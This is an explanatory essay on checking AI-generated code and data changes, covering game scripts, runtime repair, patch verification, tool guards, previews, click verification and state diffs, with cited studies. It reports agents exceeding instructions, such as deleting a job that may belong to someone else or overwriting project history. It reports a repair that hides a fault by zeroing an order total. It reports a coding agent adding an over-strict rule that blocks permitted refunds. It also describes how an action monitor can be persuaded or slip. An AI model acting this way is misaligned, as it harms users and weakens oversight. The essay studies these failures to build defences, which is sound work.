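| Compile | The reference to `GuardAI` | A call that deletes the player's saved games |
| Allow only listed functions | The call that deletes saved games | A search for a second torch, which the scene doesn't have |
| Run in a copy of the scene | The crash when the script can't find the second torch | New sparks in every frame, which fill the memory after ten minutes |
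| Limit time and memory | The endless sparks | A guard with a speed of −4 |
| Test invariants | The negative speed | Villagers who run from the torch along with the guards |

Parsing and compiling require few resources and no scene, but they miss errors that appear only when the code runs. In *Mage*, 168 of the 312 scripts written without the detailed description compiled, and 33 of those then failed to run.

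C# has functions that call other functions by name. The list of allowed functions has to exclude them, because a script could use them to build the name of a forbidden function while it runs and call it. The list should also exclude anything that reaches beyond the game, such as network requests, because a test in a copy of the scene would otherwise have real effects.

Running a script in a copy shows only what happens during the test. If nobody lights the torch in the copy, the script never reaches the lines that make the guards run. The test should therefore light the torch and move a guard and a villager towards it. In *Mage*, a script passed the runtime test if its start function finished and Unity closed cleanly. Liu and Tatar acknowledge that passing this test doesn't show that a person could play the game and win.

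The time limit has to apply from the start of the test, because a script with an endless loop would never return a result. No program can decide for every possible script whether it will finish, so the software has to stop a script that takes too long. It also needs to run the copy in a separate process, because Unity normally runs scripts on the thread that draws the picture, and an endless loop there would freeze the player's game. The memory limit should still apply after loading, since a short test may end long before the sparks become a problem.

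Invariants catch only violations of rules that somebody has written down. "Speed is never negative" is easy to think of, but no general rule of the game forbids villagers from running away. To detect that mistake, the software has to compare the script's effects with the player's request. If all the checks pass, the game loads the script.

### Languages that leave less room for error

A restricted language makes some of these checks unnecessary, because the model can't express the errors they would catch. *Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) presents a game in which players invent spells and materials by describing them. The model picks components from a fixed set and fills in their values as JSON, instead of writing C#. For "a controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call", the model produced a wind projectile that the player can steer, with a button that teleports the player.

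A validation program checks that the components exist and that the values are within range. It fills in a default for any missing value, and if the whole script is unusable, the spell fails harmlessly. Defaults suit a game, where a spell that flies at an unexpected speed does little damage, but in a shop application, silently setting a missing quantity to 1 would be a wrong edit.

Drake and Dong tested four models with 100 descriptions and six ways of prompting, producing 2,400 scripts. Depending on the model and prompt, 96 to 100% of the spells were valid. For materials, the range was 76 to 100%, because their rules have to come in the right order. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, had the lowest rate. These rates include scripts that the validation program had repaired, so the models' own output was somewhat worse.

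Validity is also weak evidence that a spell does what the player meant. Drake and Dong had GPT-4.1 rate the valid scripts, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on spells. Six people also played the game and gave a median rating of 4 out of 5, both for matching their idea and for following instructions, but their ratings correlated only weakly with GPT-4.1's (0.37 and 0.34). Some players enjoyed spells that had little to do with their request. In another experiment, a model had to rebuild existing spells from written descriptions. It came closer to the originals when the descriptions were technical than when they were narrative, although most players would naturally write narrative ones.

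*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) goes further and restricts the model while it writes, blocking any continuation that can't become a valid program. The method creates talents and effects for the game Dungeon Crawl Infinite in a reduced version of Lua, a common scripting language. The paper proves that every script the method completes will run to completion without runtime errors. This rules out malformed code, invented functions, crashes and endless loops. A valid script could still ruin the game, for example by adding a talent that kills every monster in one blow.

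A restricted language can't express every request. Without a component for fleeing, a player can't make the guards afraid of fire. Unrestricted code could create that behaviour, but when it fails, the player gets a compiler error that may have no obvious connection to guards or torches. Messages about unsupported requests would have helped Drake and Dong's players, some of whom struggled to work out what the game could do.

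Developers can also set the structure of a generated object in advance and reuse their own code for its behaviour. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes schemas that specify which parts a model must generate for an object such as a car. The software then adapts existing scripts to the new shape.

Story2Game, a system for text adventures that Zhou describes in *Narrative Pathways*, leaves the set of actions open but adds a description of what each action should do. A model writes a story and then builds a game from it. The model also generates each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and its effects, which are the changes it should make. For putting out a torch, the precondition is that the torch is lit, and the effect is that it no longer is.

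A program can compare an action's stated effects with the state after the action, whereas ordinary code provides nothing so specific to check. But the same model writes both the code and the effects. If it omits the sound of the fire from the code, as happened in *RAVEN*, it may also omit it from the list of effects, and the comparison then won't detect the omission.

### Why removing a script doesn't undo it

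Suppose the script for the frightened guards passes every check, but the player dislikes the result. The script has raised each guard's speed from 4 to 8, switched off their patrols and made one guard drop a key. When the game removes the script, the guards stop running from fire, but they still move at speed 8 and don't patrol, and the dropped key is still on the floor. If the player has already used the key to open the gate, the gate stays open.

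This happens because the game stores its code and its state separately, so deleting the script doesn't undo its changes to the state. Objects that the script created also remain, unless the game has a record of which ones they are. If the script set another part of the game to call one of its functions every minute, that function may keep running.

The developer can make some of these changes reversible by not letting scripts overwrite basic values. The game could calculate speed like this:

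speed = base speed × modifier

The script then adds a modifier that doubles the speed and leaves the base speed of 4 unchanged. When the game removes the script and its modifier, the speed returns to 4. If the script had written 8 over the 4, the game would have no record of the old value, and loading the script twice by mistake could have raised the speed to 16.

Drake and Dong's game suits this approach because it stores behaviours as data attached to objects and can remove a behaviour by deleting its data. Deleting the data doesn't close the open gate, which is by then an ordinary part of the game's state. To close it, the game needs a snapshot from before the script ran or a log of every change.

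### Repairs that write new state

Some errors appear only after the code is live. A program usually stops at an unhandled exception, an error it has no instructions for handling. *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents Healer, a system that uses a language model to keep the program running. If line *i* fails, Healer sends the model the source code, the error message and the current state. The model writes replacement code for that one occasion, Healer runs it on the state, and the program continues from line *i* + 1 with the resulting state.

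In one example, a program that collects system logs tried to create a folder that already existed. The model's code added `_tmp` to the name and created a new folder. The program kept running and didn't lose the logs. But any other program that looks for them in the original folder won't find them, so the repair may have caused a problem for those programs instead.

Sun and colleagues tested Healer on 1,185 errors that would otherwise have crashed Python programs. With GPT-4, the program continued in 72.8% of cases and gave the right result in 39.6%, compared with 4.3% when the error was ignored. In the other 33.2%, or about 390 cases, the program continued but gave a wrong result, so a visible crash became a silent failure.

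Additional training on successful repairs didn't reliably reduce the silent failures. On a set of 228 errors, it raised GPT-3.5's correct results from 71 to 90, but the number of programs that continued with a wrong result also rose, from 49 to 68. For the smaller CodeQwen, correct results rose from 38 to 63, and the number of programs that continued with a wrong result fell from 53 to 49. Current models would probably repair more errors correctly than these older ones. Good repairs would still be hard to tell from bad ones in a live application, because it has no test case with the expected answer.

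Suppose a fault in the shop erases the total of order 1043 after the customer has removed the lamp. The line that charges the card raises an exception because there is no amount to charge. A model whose task is to keep the program running might set the total to 0. The next line then runs, and the shop sends out two mugs and a poster free of charge. The repair has removed the only sign of the fault, which was the exception. Healer also leaves the faulty line in the program, so the next order with the same problem will trigger a new repair, and the model may choose a different total.

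Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's repairs sometimes skipped important logic in the original code. They suggest limiting the model to a set of safe functions and running its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system. A sandbox can stop the repair from deleting files, but it can't ensure that the new state is correct, and the program continues with that state as soon as the repair finishes.

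The software should therefore test the repaired state against the invariants before the program continues. For order 1043, it would find a total of 0 even though the lines add up to $32, and it could stop the order before charging the card. For a spark effect in a game, a wrong repair does so little harm that the developer may prefer to let the program continue.

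## Checking a proposed change before it takes effect

The shop's software should check every patch to order 1043 before committing it, because the shop may charge a card seconds later. Unlike a game changing a spark effect, it can't let a doubtful change through. PatchOptic, which Bai and Cai designed for workflows in which several steps change the same data, runs six checks before a patch is committed.

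### Read, write and source regions

For each step, the developer declares three sets of paths. The read region *R* contains the data the model sees, the write region *W* contains the data its patch may change, and the source region *P* contains the data the patch may read while the software applies it. *P* is necessary because the JSON Patch operations "copy" and "move" take a value from another path, and "test" compares an existing value with a given one. Every path in *P* must also be in *R*, and in the prototype the two are identical.

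Suppose the record of order 1043 also contains a status, a gift note and some customer data. The developer could declare these regions for the step that edits the order:

| Paths | Read | Write | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/lines`, `/total`, `/address`, `/note` | yes | yes | yes |
| `/status`, `/customer/addresses` | yes | no | yes |
| `/customer/default_address`, `/customer/card` | no | no | no |

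Permission for a path covers everything below it, so `/lines` includes `/lines/1/item`.

Of four possible patches, one is good and three are bad. The good patch tests that line 1 is the lamp, removes it, sets the total to $32 and sets the address to "office". The first bad patch does all this and also changes the customer's default address. The second adds the operation `{"op": "copy", "from": "/customer/card", "path": "/note"}`, which would print the card number on the gift note. The model can't see the card number, but it could guess the path or get it from malicious text it has read. The third bad patch removes the lamp and changes the address but leaves the total at $72.

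| Check | Good patch | Default address | Card number | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase: may this step run now? | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Write scope: are all changed paths in *W*? | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Source scope: are all paths the patch reads in *P*? | pass | | **fail** | pass |
| Applicability: can the software carry out every operation? | pass | | | pass |
| Schema: does the result have the right fields and types? | pass | | | pass |
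| Invariants: do the shop's rules still hold? | pass | | | **fail** |

The good patch would fail the phase check if the warehouse had already started packing. A patch that removes `/lines/7` fails the applicability check, and one that sets the total to "thirty-two" fails the schema check.

The last two checks examine the result, so the software has to apply the patch to a copy first. If *x* is the current state and *p* the patch, then:

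commit(*p*, *x*) = apply(*p*, *x*) if *p* passes every check, and *x* otherwise

A rejected patch leaves the order unchanged. The software also has to prevent other changes to the order between the checks and the commit, because they could make the check results out of date.

Developers can also use the regions before a model runs, to find steps that can run in either order. Suppose step *A* changes the address and step *B* writes the gift note. Bai and Cai show that the order doesn't affect the result if *W_A* doesn't overlap *W_B*, *R_A* doesn't overlap *W_B*, and *R_B* doesn't overlap *W_A*. In the table, the address step reads the note, so the developer would first have to narrow what that step reads. The proof also assumes that a step always produces the same patch from the same input, but a language model may not.

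### What PatchBench measured

Bai and Cai tested the system on PatchBench, a set of 46 cases they wrote by hand, covering finance, marketing, medicine, science, software and customer support. The software should accept the patch in 22 cases and reject it in the other 24. They ran each case ten times with GPT-5-mini and ten times with the much weaker Mistral 7B, under six combinations of views and checks, for 5,520 runs in total.

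GPT-5-mini also graded the accepted results. A result passed as semantically correct if it scored at least 0.80 for content and revealed no protected data. These are the results for four of the six combinations with GPT-5-mini as the acting model:

| What the model saw | Checks | Semantically correct | Content score | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | None | 0.61 | 0.93 | 31.5% |
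| Full state | All | 0.62 | 0.93 | 27.6% |
| Relevant part | Patch is well-formed | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.7% |
| Relevant part | All | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.2% |

Showing the model only the relevant part of the state raised the share of correct results from about 0.61 to between 0.78 and 0.80. The whole gain came from fewer leaks. The content score didn't change, so the result is no evidence that a narrower view makes a model's edits more accurate. With Mistral, the narrower view on its own lowered the content score from 0.86 to 0.84, mainly because the model left things out.

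The combinations that included these two checks let through no patches in which a model acted in the wrong phase or wrote outside its region. The combinations without them let through 5 to 9 such patches per round of 46 cases with Mistral, and 2 to 3 with GPT-5-mini. In one marketing case, Mistral wrote a single patch that both approved a campaign and scheduled its delivery, although the workflow required approval first.

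Bai and Cai also submitted nine prepared patches that copied, moved or tested hidden data, like the one with the card number. The source check rejected all nine. Without it, the checks on phase and write scope rejected only one, because a patch can put forbidden data in a permitted field.

Of the 24 cases that should end in a rejection, the full system with Mistral blocked only 3 per round, compared with 6 when the model saw the full state. The verifier was equally strict in both conditions, but a model that can't see a protected value often makes one up, and the patch then breaks no declared rule. However, none of the results wrongly accepted with the narrower view contained a protected value word for word, compared with 9 per round when the full state was visible.

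### Permitted values that are wrong

None of the six checks catches a permitted value that is wrong. A patch with the invented address "123 Office Street" passes all six. A patch that removes the poster instead of the lamp and sets the total to $64 also passes.

The shop can prevent the invented address by not accepting free text. If the schema allows only the names of the customer's saved addresses, validation accepts "office" but rejects "123 Office Street". If orders have to contain the full street address, the model can write a "copy" operation from `/customer/addresses/office` instead of typing the street. The model could still choose "home" by mistake, but the parcel would at least go to one of the customer's saved addresses.

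Order numbers and other identifiers should come from a lookup too. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) describes CommitJIT, a program that supervises agents operating screens. Before such an agent enters or submits data, CommitJIT traces identifiers, amounts and dates back to the documents the agent is authorised to use. The shop could similarly refuse any order number that didn't appear in a lookup for the logged-in customer.

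That stops the model from using an invented number, but not from choosing the wrong real one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user of a coding agent wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, took the genuine identifier of the job with the most similar name and tried to delete that job, although it could have been somebody else's.

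If several records match, the software should ask the user which one they mean. Ordinary code can enforce this. The lookup returns every match, and the function that changes a record cannot run until the user has picked one. Leaving the decision to the model is risky, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested readily acted on the first match when the search hid the second. If a customer has two saved offices, for example, the shop would show both addresses and wait for the customer to choose.

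### Guards inside the tools

A function such as `remove_item` can run its own checks. It has access to the current order and the shop's rules, so it can reject a request to remove an item from a packed parcel and return the reason. The model bases its next step on that reason.

*ECDYSIS* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied how a coding agent can improve the software around a model by analysing failed runs. Some of these runs came from a simulated shop, where a customer can change the items in an order once. After such a change, the software sent the model a message that the whole order could still be cancelled. But the cancellation tool refused every order whose items had changed, so a model that relied on the message would promise the customer a cancellation it could not make. The coding agent corrected the message and did not change the tool. Generating both the message and the refusal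 from the same rule would keep them consistent.

In a simulated airline, the model tried to look up a reservation by calling `update_reservation_baggages` with the number of bags already booked, instead of calling a reading function. The number of bags stayed the same, but the call added an entry to the payment history that could distort a later refund. The coding agent added a guard that rejects the call if the requested numbers match the current ones and directs the model to the reading function. In the shop, `set_address` could do the same when the order already has the requested address.

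A guard can also be too strict. In another retail run, a customer returned an item without saying where the refund should go, and the model chose a gift card. The benchmark's correct answer was the original payment method. The coding agent responded by blocking all refunds to gift cards. This prevented the error but also blocked valid refunds, because the shop's policy allows gift cards when a customer asks for one. A better guard would allow a gift card refund only after the customer has chosen it.

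Many of the changes compensated for a weakness in the model instead of repairing a fault in the software. These made up 60% of the changes when the coding agent dealt with failures one at a time. The share rose to 76% when the agent grouped similar failures, but was 45% when several models also debated the cause first. Five of the paper's authors classified the changes by majority vote. Such a change isn't always harmful, since some weaknesses recur across tasks. But a developer who adds a prohibition after every failure should also test it on requests that the policy permits. A test with a customer who asks for a gift card would have exposed the bad rule.

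### Previews and confirmation

The customer knows which item they meant and where their office is, so they can recognise errors that no rule in the shop covers. For that they need to see the change itself:

| | Now | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 at $40 | removed |
| Total | $72 | $32 |
| Delivery | home, 8 Elm Road | office, 40 Station Street |

The software should compute this preview by applying the patch to a copy of the order. If the model wrote the preview as a summary, it would leave out any collateral change it had failed to detect. The preview should show the full street address, because the label "office" would look right even if the saved address were out of date. It should list changes the customer didn't ask for, and effects such as a charge, at the top. After the customer agrees, the software has to commit exactly the patch it showed. If the order has changed in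 the meantime, the software has to prepare a new preview.

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an early system for editing text with a language model. InkSync shows each proposed edit at its place in the document, with added and deleted words in different colours, and the user accepts or dismisses each one before it takes effect. If an edit adds new information, InkSync displays a warning and suggests web searches the user can open to verify it. A separate auditing view marks all the text that came from the model.

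Laban and colleagues tested how many errors people notice by asking 35 participants to adapt emails about travel destinations using a model instructed to make about half of its suggestions subtly wrong. Participants kept 23.4% of the wrong edits out of the text without warnings, and 43.5% with warnings and suggested searches. Adding a later audit of the finished email raised the share of errors prevented or detected to 73%.

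Even with the warnings, participants at first let more than half of the errors into the text. They edited without the warnings before editing with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The warnings also relied on the model to label its own edits as new information. In a shop, code can detect a new address more reliably by comparing it with the saved ones. Checking an edit took 44 seconds on average, which is reasonable for an important email but too long for every line of an order.

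People who see many requests for approval tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

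The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify running commands without individual approval. Real users would still have to be several times more attentive than these testers for confirmation to be a dependable safeguard.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan may simply give them more to disagree with, but it also lets them decide once about the whole task, in terms they understand. The shop should ask once about the complete change to order 1043, rather than separately about the lamp and the address. It can skip the question for changes that are easy to reverse, such as an edit to the gift note.

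A second model can review actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's experiment, this automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers caught only 6 of the dangerous commands it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the tools' results, because these may contain malicious instructions. It therefore can't tell whether a job number came from a lookup or the agent made it up, and the shop would need ordinary code to verify that.

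In Anthropic's earlier test of an older version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The equivalent mistake in the shop would be to take "send it to my office" as permission to change the default address.

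### Checking a click in advance

An agent that operates a screen offers no patch to preview, only a click at some position. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, deal with this in VeriSafe Agent, a system for phone apps. A language model first translates the user's request into rules of this form:

*p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ∧ … ∧ *pₙ* → *o*

The conditions *p*₁ to *pₙ* must all hold before the agent may reach the objective *o*. For order 1043, a rule could be:

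Order(number = 1043) ∧ Items(lamp = false) ∧ Delivery(address = "office") → Save

When the agent proposes a click, a library inside the app intercepts it and works out which state the click would lead to. Ordinary code then compares that state with the rules. The check uses a language model only once, at the start, so each additional click requires little extra computation.

A condition can be false for a good reason. For example, an agent that wants three mugs may have to press "+" twice, and the quantity is two after the first press. For most clicks, a violation therefore produces only a warning, and the agent can proceed by repeating the click. For a critical click such as "Save", the system blocks the action until every condition holds. But the agent itself marks which clicks are critical, so the block doesn't apply if the agent fails to mark "Save".

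Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded series of actions, and for the other half the researchers changed a detail so that the actions no longer fitted. In its best configuration, which included a prepared list of conditions that might be relevant, the system raised a false alarm for 4 of the 150 matching instructions (2.7%) and missed 1 of the 150 mismatches (0.7%). It judged 98.3% of the 300 instructions correctly with the list and 94.3% without it.

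Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge each action before it happened. On complex instructions, which averaged 19 steps, it raised false alarms in 60% of the correct cases. Its feedback was also less useful than feedback from the rules. An agent that had completed 10 of 25 complex tasks unaided completed 9 more with feedback from the rules, or 13 more when the system had the prepared list, but no more with GPT-4o's comments. Current models would probably be better judges, so the gap may have narrowed.

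The app's developer has to define each state, which takes 5 to 10 lines of code. Lee and colleagues had no access to the commercial apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand, which nobody could do for every app. A single wrong condition in the translation can also block a correct task until the agent gives up. Because users and apps word things differently, the system treats two texts as equal if another model rates them as similar enough. That is sensible for "Jan 01" and "January 1st", but it might also accept 14 Station Street for 40 Station Street, so addresses and order numbers need an exact comparison.

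Later work tries to combine the methods. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) argues that such rules are hard to scale and ignore context, and it pairs a formal verifier with a model that judges the situation. *CORA* (2026) describes the remaining options as brittle rules, judges that are expensive to run, and confirmations that slow the user down.

Abrich reduces the number of checks instead. If a check wrongly stops a correct step with probability *ε*, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *T* steps is:

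1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵀ*

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a correct run of 25 steps has a 72.3% chance of at least one false alarm. But most clicks only open menus or pages. If the software checks only the two clicks that change data, the chance falls to 9.75%, and every change to the data is still checked. In a test on recorded desktop sessions, a model that judged every step raised a false alarm in all 63 correct runs. A smaller model that judged only the steps that change data raised false alarms in 17.5 to 19.0% of the correct runs after calibration. But it detected at most 28% of the 57 failed runs, partly because screenshots often don't show the incorrect data.

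How strict such a system should be depends on how much disruption a stop causes. On 52 runs of administrative tasks in healthcare, Abrich set CommitJIT to check before and after each commit and to stop whenever it couldn't confirm that everything was in order. The share of runs that were wrong but accepted as complete fell from 61.5% without CommitJIT to 1.9% with it. The share that finished correctly without human help also fell, from 38.5% to 11.5%. CommitJIT handed 45 of the 52 runs to a person, and in 17 of these the agent had done everything right. A clinic may accept that many handoffs for patient records, but a shop whose customers had to wait for an employee after most requests would do better to let them edit their orders themselves.

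## Checking what the change actually did

A change can pass every check before the commit and still leave the application in a wrong state, because the database may do more than was requested. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database reports success, but a trigger (a rule that runs automatically inside the database) also adds a notification that nobody approved. When an agent clicks through a website, there is no patch to check. In both cases, the software has to check the application's state after the change.

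### Comparing expected and observed changes

For order 1043, the software would go through these steps:

1. It saves the state before the change, including parts that nobody expects to change.
2. It writes down the expected changes, *E*.
3. It applies the change, or lets the agent do so.
4. It reads the state back with its own query, ignoring the model's message and the tool's reply.
5. It computes the state diff between the saved state and the new one, which gives the observed changes, *O*.
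6. It classifies every difference between *E* and *O*.

Rereading only the invoice would have confirmed the payment but missed the notification, so steps 1 and 4 must cover more than the record named in the request. The agent under test should not supply either list. Zhang and colleagues call relying on the agent's own lists "self-attestation".

Suppose an agent edited order 1043 through the shop's website. It removed the lamp, typed in an address it had made up and accidentally pressed "+" beside the poster. The page then failed to recalculate the total.

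| Field | Before | Expected | Observed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 at $40 | removed | removed | correct |
| Total | $72 | $32 | $72 | missed |
| Address | home | office | 123 Office Street | wrong value |
| Poster quantity | 1 | 1 | 2 | unexpected |

Each entry in *E* and *O* consists of a field and its new value. A missed change is in *E* but not in *O*, and an unexpected change is in *O* but not in *E*. If *E* and *O* contain the same field with different values, the software recognises a wrong value. The address, for example, is "office" in *E* and "123 Office Street" in *O*. *StateForge* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for agents, likewise counts a match only if both the path and the value agree.

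Two measures summarise the result:

precision = |*E* ∩ *O*| / |*O*| = 1/3

recall = |*E* ∩ *O*| / |*E*| = 1/3

The agent made three changes and should have made three, but only one of its changes was correct, so precision and recall are both 1/3. If the agent changes nothing, recall is 0 and precision is undefined because *O* is empty.

The software can decide about a single order by checking only whether *E* and *O* are identical. Precision and recall are useful over many runs, because two models with the same failure rate may need different remedies. Low recall suggests that a model misses dependent changes, which ordinary code could make instead, while low precision suggests that it needs narrower permissions. Neither number measures harm, since an extra poster and a deleted customer account each count as one unexpected change.

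Some differences are harmless. The shop probably updates a "last edited" time with every write, so *E* should list that field and accept any value for it. In a shopping task, Zhang and colleagues matched new items in the cart by their business data and ignored system-assigned identifiers, but they still counted duplicates.

A state diff also shows only the net result. If the agent removes the lamp, puts it back and removes it again, the diff is the same as for one removal, although the customer may have received three emails. Counting the writes would reveal the extra changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses such counts for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The counts don't include the values written, so the paper leaves 33 runs with normal counts unconfirmed. The shop needs both the diff and a log of writes.

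Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison on 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks. They worked out the expected changes in advance and then introduced faults by leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. Their system, EffectMatch, rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong state and accepted all 36 runs without a fault. A simpler workflow, which discarded changes only when a tool returned an error, accepted all 117 wrong results. It also discarded 12 runs in which a repeated write had caused an error but the final state was right.

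The perfect score depended on the expected changes being correct, and the researchers had planted the faults. When they ran live agents on six tasks, all 108 runs reached the right state. This shows that the comparison can accept correct work, but not that it catches agents' own mistakes. On local tasks, EffectMatch added about a millisecond, far less than a model call takes.

Where the database allows it, the software can compute the diff inside an open transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. EffectMatch does this with the PostgreSQL database, so it can detect the trigger's notification in time to discard it.

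### Where the expected changes come from

A model that mistakes the poster for the lamp will also write the wrong *E*. If it then makes exactly the changes in *E*, precision and recall will both be 1 even though the customer still has the lamp.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software when one agent writes both the program and its tests. The program passes the tests but doesn't do what was requested, because the agent based both on the same misreading of the request. A second agent can write better tests only if it doesn't pick up that misreading, for example from the first agent's code or explanations. Two agents that run on the same model may share some errors even when they work separately, and the paper leaves open how large this effect is.

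Models write unreliable checks even without a shared misreading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone, then ran the tests on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs. Depending on the model, the tests accepted the correct program in 30 to 56% of cases and rejected 13 to 84% of the wrong ones. The second range is rough because the 13% figure, for Claude Fable 5, comes from only seven code repositories. A change to one order is much easier to specify than a program, but a shop that let a model write *E* should still expect some false alarms and missed errors.

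Ordinary code is a better source for most of *E*. Once it has the intended change, it can calculate the new total as 72 − 40 = 32 and look up the office address. Zhang and colleagues did this for cancellations, where the shop's rules determine which items haven't shipped and how much to refund. The model still chooses the lamp, but the customer can confirm that choice. If the shop showed a preview before the commit, *E* can be the version the customer accepted.

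The list has to include values. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a service may carry out only part of a request. A check that an invoice row exists would pass even if the amount were missing, so their check also compares the invoice number and the amount.

Sometimes *E* is stated only in words. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, uses code to find the changed database rows and has another model judge whether the changes match the task and include nothing else. That model can still misjudge the rows, but it works from the actual changes rather than the agent's account of them.

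Invariants can catch some errors even when *E* is wrong, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the request. After the agent's visit to the website, the two mugs and two posters cost $40, so a total of $72 is an error whatever the customer wanted.

### Changes by other people and agents

If the customer edits the gift note while the agent is working, the new note appears in *O* but not in *E*, and the software counts it as the agent's error. EffectMatch avoids this in PostgreSQL by locking the compared tables from the first reading until the commit. It also labels each logged write with the run that caused it. A lock is acceptable for the milliseconds a patch takes, but a shop can't lock its orders for the minutes an agent spends clicking, so labels are more practical there.

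Outside services often provide neither. In a test on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems, Zhang and colleagues changed the title of an issue while EffectMatch was handling a request. EffectMatch detected the wrong title in all 40 runs, but reading the title back did not show who had changed it.

Lost changes are harder to detect. Say the saved state contains two mugs, the customer raises the number to three, and the agent then writes back the whole order with two. The states before and after both contain two mugs, so *O* can match *E* even though the agent has overwritten the customer's edit. A version number that goes up by one with every write reveals the loss. If the order was at version 7, the agent's single write should produce version 8. Version 9 means somebody else wrote to the order in between.

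Such losses also happen in coding. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they wrote to a file through shell commands, all three overwrote an edit made since they had read the file. Of the three built-in editing tools, only Claude Code's rejected a write based on an outdated version. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this error "stale generation": an agent reads a value, the value changes while the model is still writing, and the agent commits a result that depends on the old value. Slow models and long tasks leave more time for this to happen.

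Two changes can also be correct separately but wrong together. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one agent deletes a definition after finding no references to it, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it. Each agent's diff contains exactly what it should, but the combined code refers to a definition that no longer exists. Only a check of the combined result, such as compiling the code, reveals the error.

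The usual ways to keep agents from interfering with each other are to run them one after another, assign each its own part of the data, or give each a copy and merge the copies later. *CoAgent* (2026) finds significant drawbacks in all three. Assigning parts in advance is particularly difficult because nobody knows beforehand which data a task will touch, as *Tracking State Footprints* points out. Anyone who lets agents work in parallel will therefore still need the comparison afterwards.

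### Values that arrive late

The shop might recalculate totals in a background job that takes two seconds. A program that reads the order before the job finishes still finds $72 and wrongly records the change as missed. The same thing happens if the shop keeps several copies of its data and the program reads one that the update hasn't reached.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return "true", "false" or "unknown", and repeat it after a pause while the answer is unknown. For the total, the software might read after one, two and four seconds, and record the change as missed only if the last reading still doesn't show it. The developer has to choose how long to wait from experience with the service, because a late update at first looks the same as a missing one. If the wait is too short, the software may repeat a change that has already gone through.

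Unexpected changes can be late too. If a nightly job copies the address of the latest order into the customer's account, a comparison after four seconds won't show that change. The software should therefore compare again before an important step, such as packing the parcel. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) warns that even repeated reading may miss rapid updates, for example when a value changes and changes back between two readings.

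### When only the screen is available

Some applications don't let outside software access their data, so the check has to use the screen. It should first reload the page, because the page the agent left open may show edits that the application never saved.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of check on 120 desktop tasks that people had also judged. Code that read the application's data agreed with the people on 113 tasks, and a model that inspected screenshots agreed on 95. Many errors are tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Before a round of automatic repairs, the code agreed with the people only 85.2% of the time. Layout is also hard to check with code, for instance whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes, and Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks for such reasons.

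A single screenshot is even weaker evidence. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model given the request and the final screenshot accepted 15 to 28% of failed runs in three test environments. Their own system lets a model open further screens, files and databases after the agent has finished, using read-only commands. The model must cite an observation for each conclusion, and the agent's statement that the task is done doesn't count as proof. This system accepted 5 to 14% of the failed runs and declined to decide on 18 to 30% of all runs. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The judge with the screenshot accepted the run, but the phone's list of stored media showed the extra clips.

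On Android tasks, Sun and colleagues' system reached a decision in 45% of runs when it could only use the screen and in 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both setups. So the lack of data mostly led to undecided cases, and an application with only a screen will need more people to settle them. One inspection took about 100 seconds, which is too long for a customer waiting in a chat but fast enough to finish before the warehouse packs the order.

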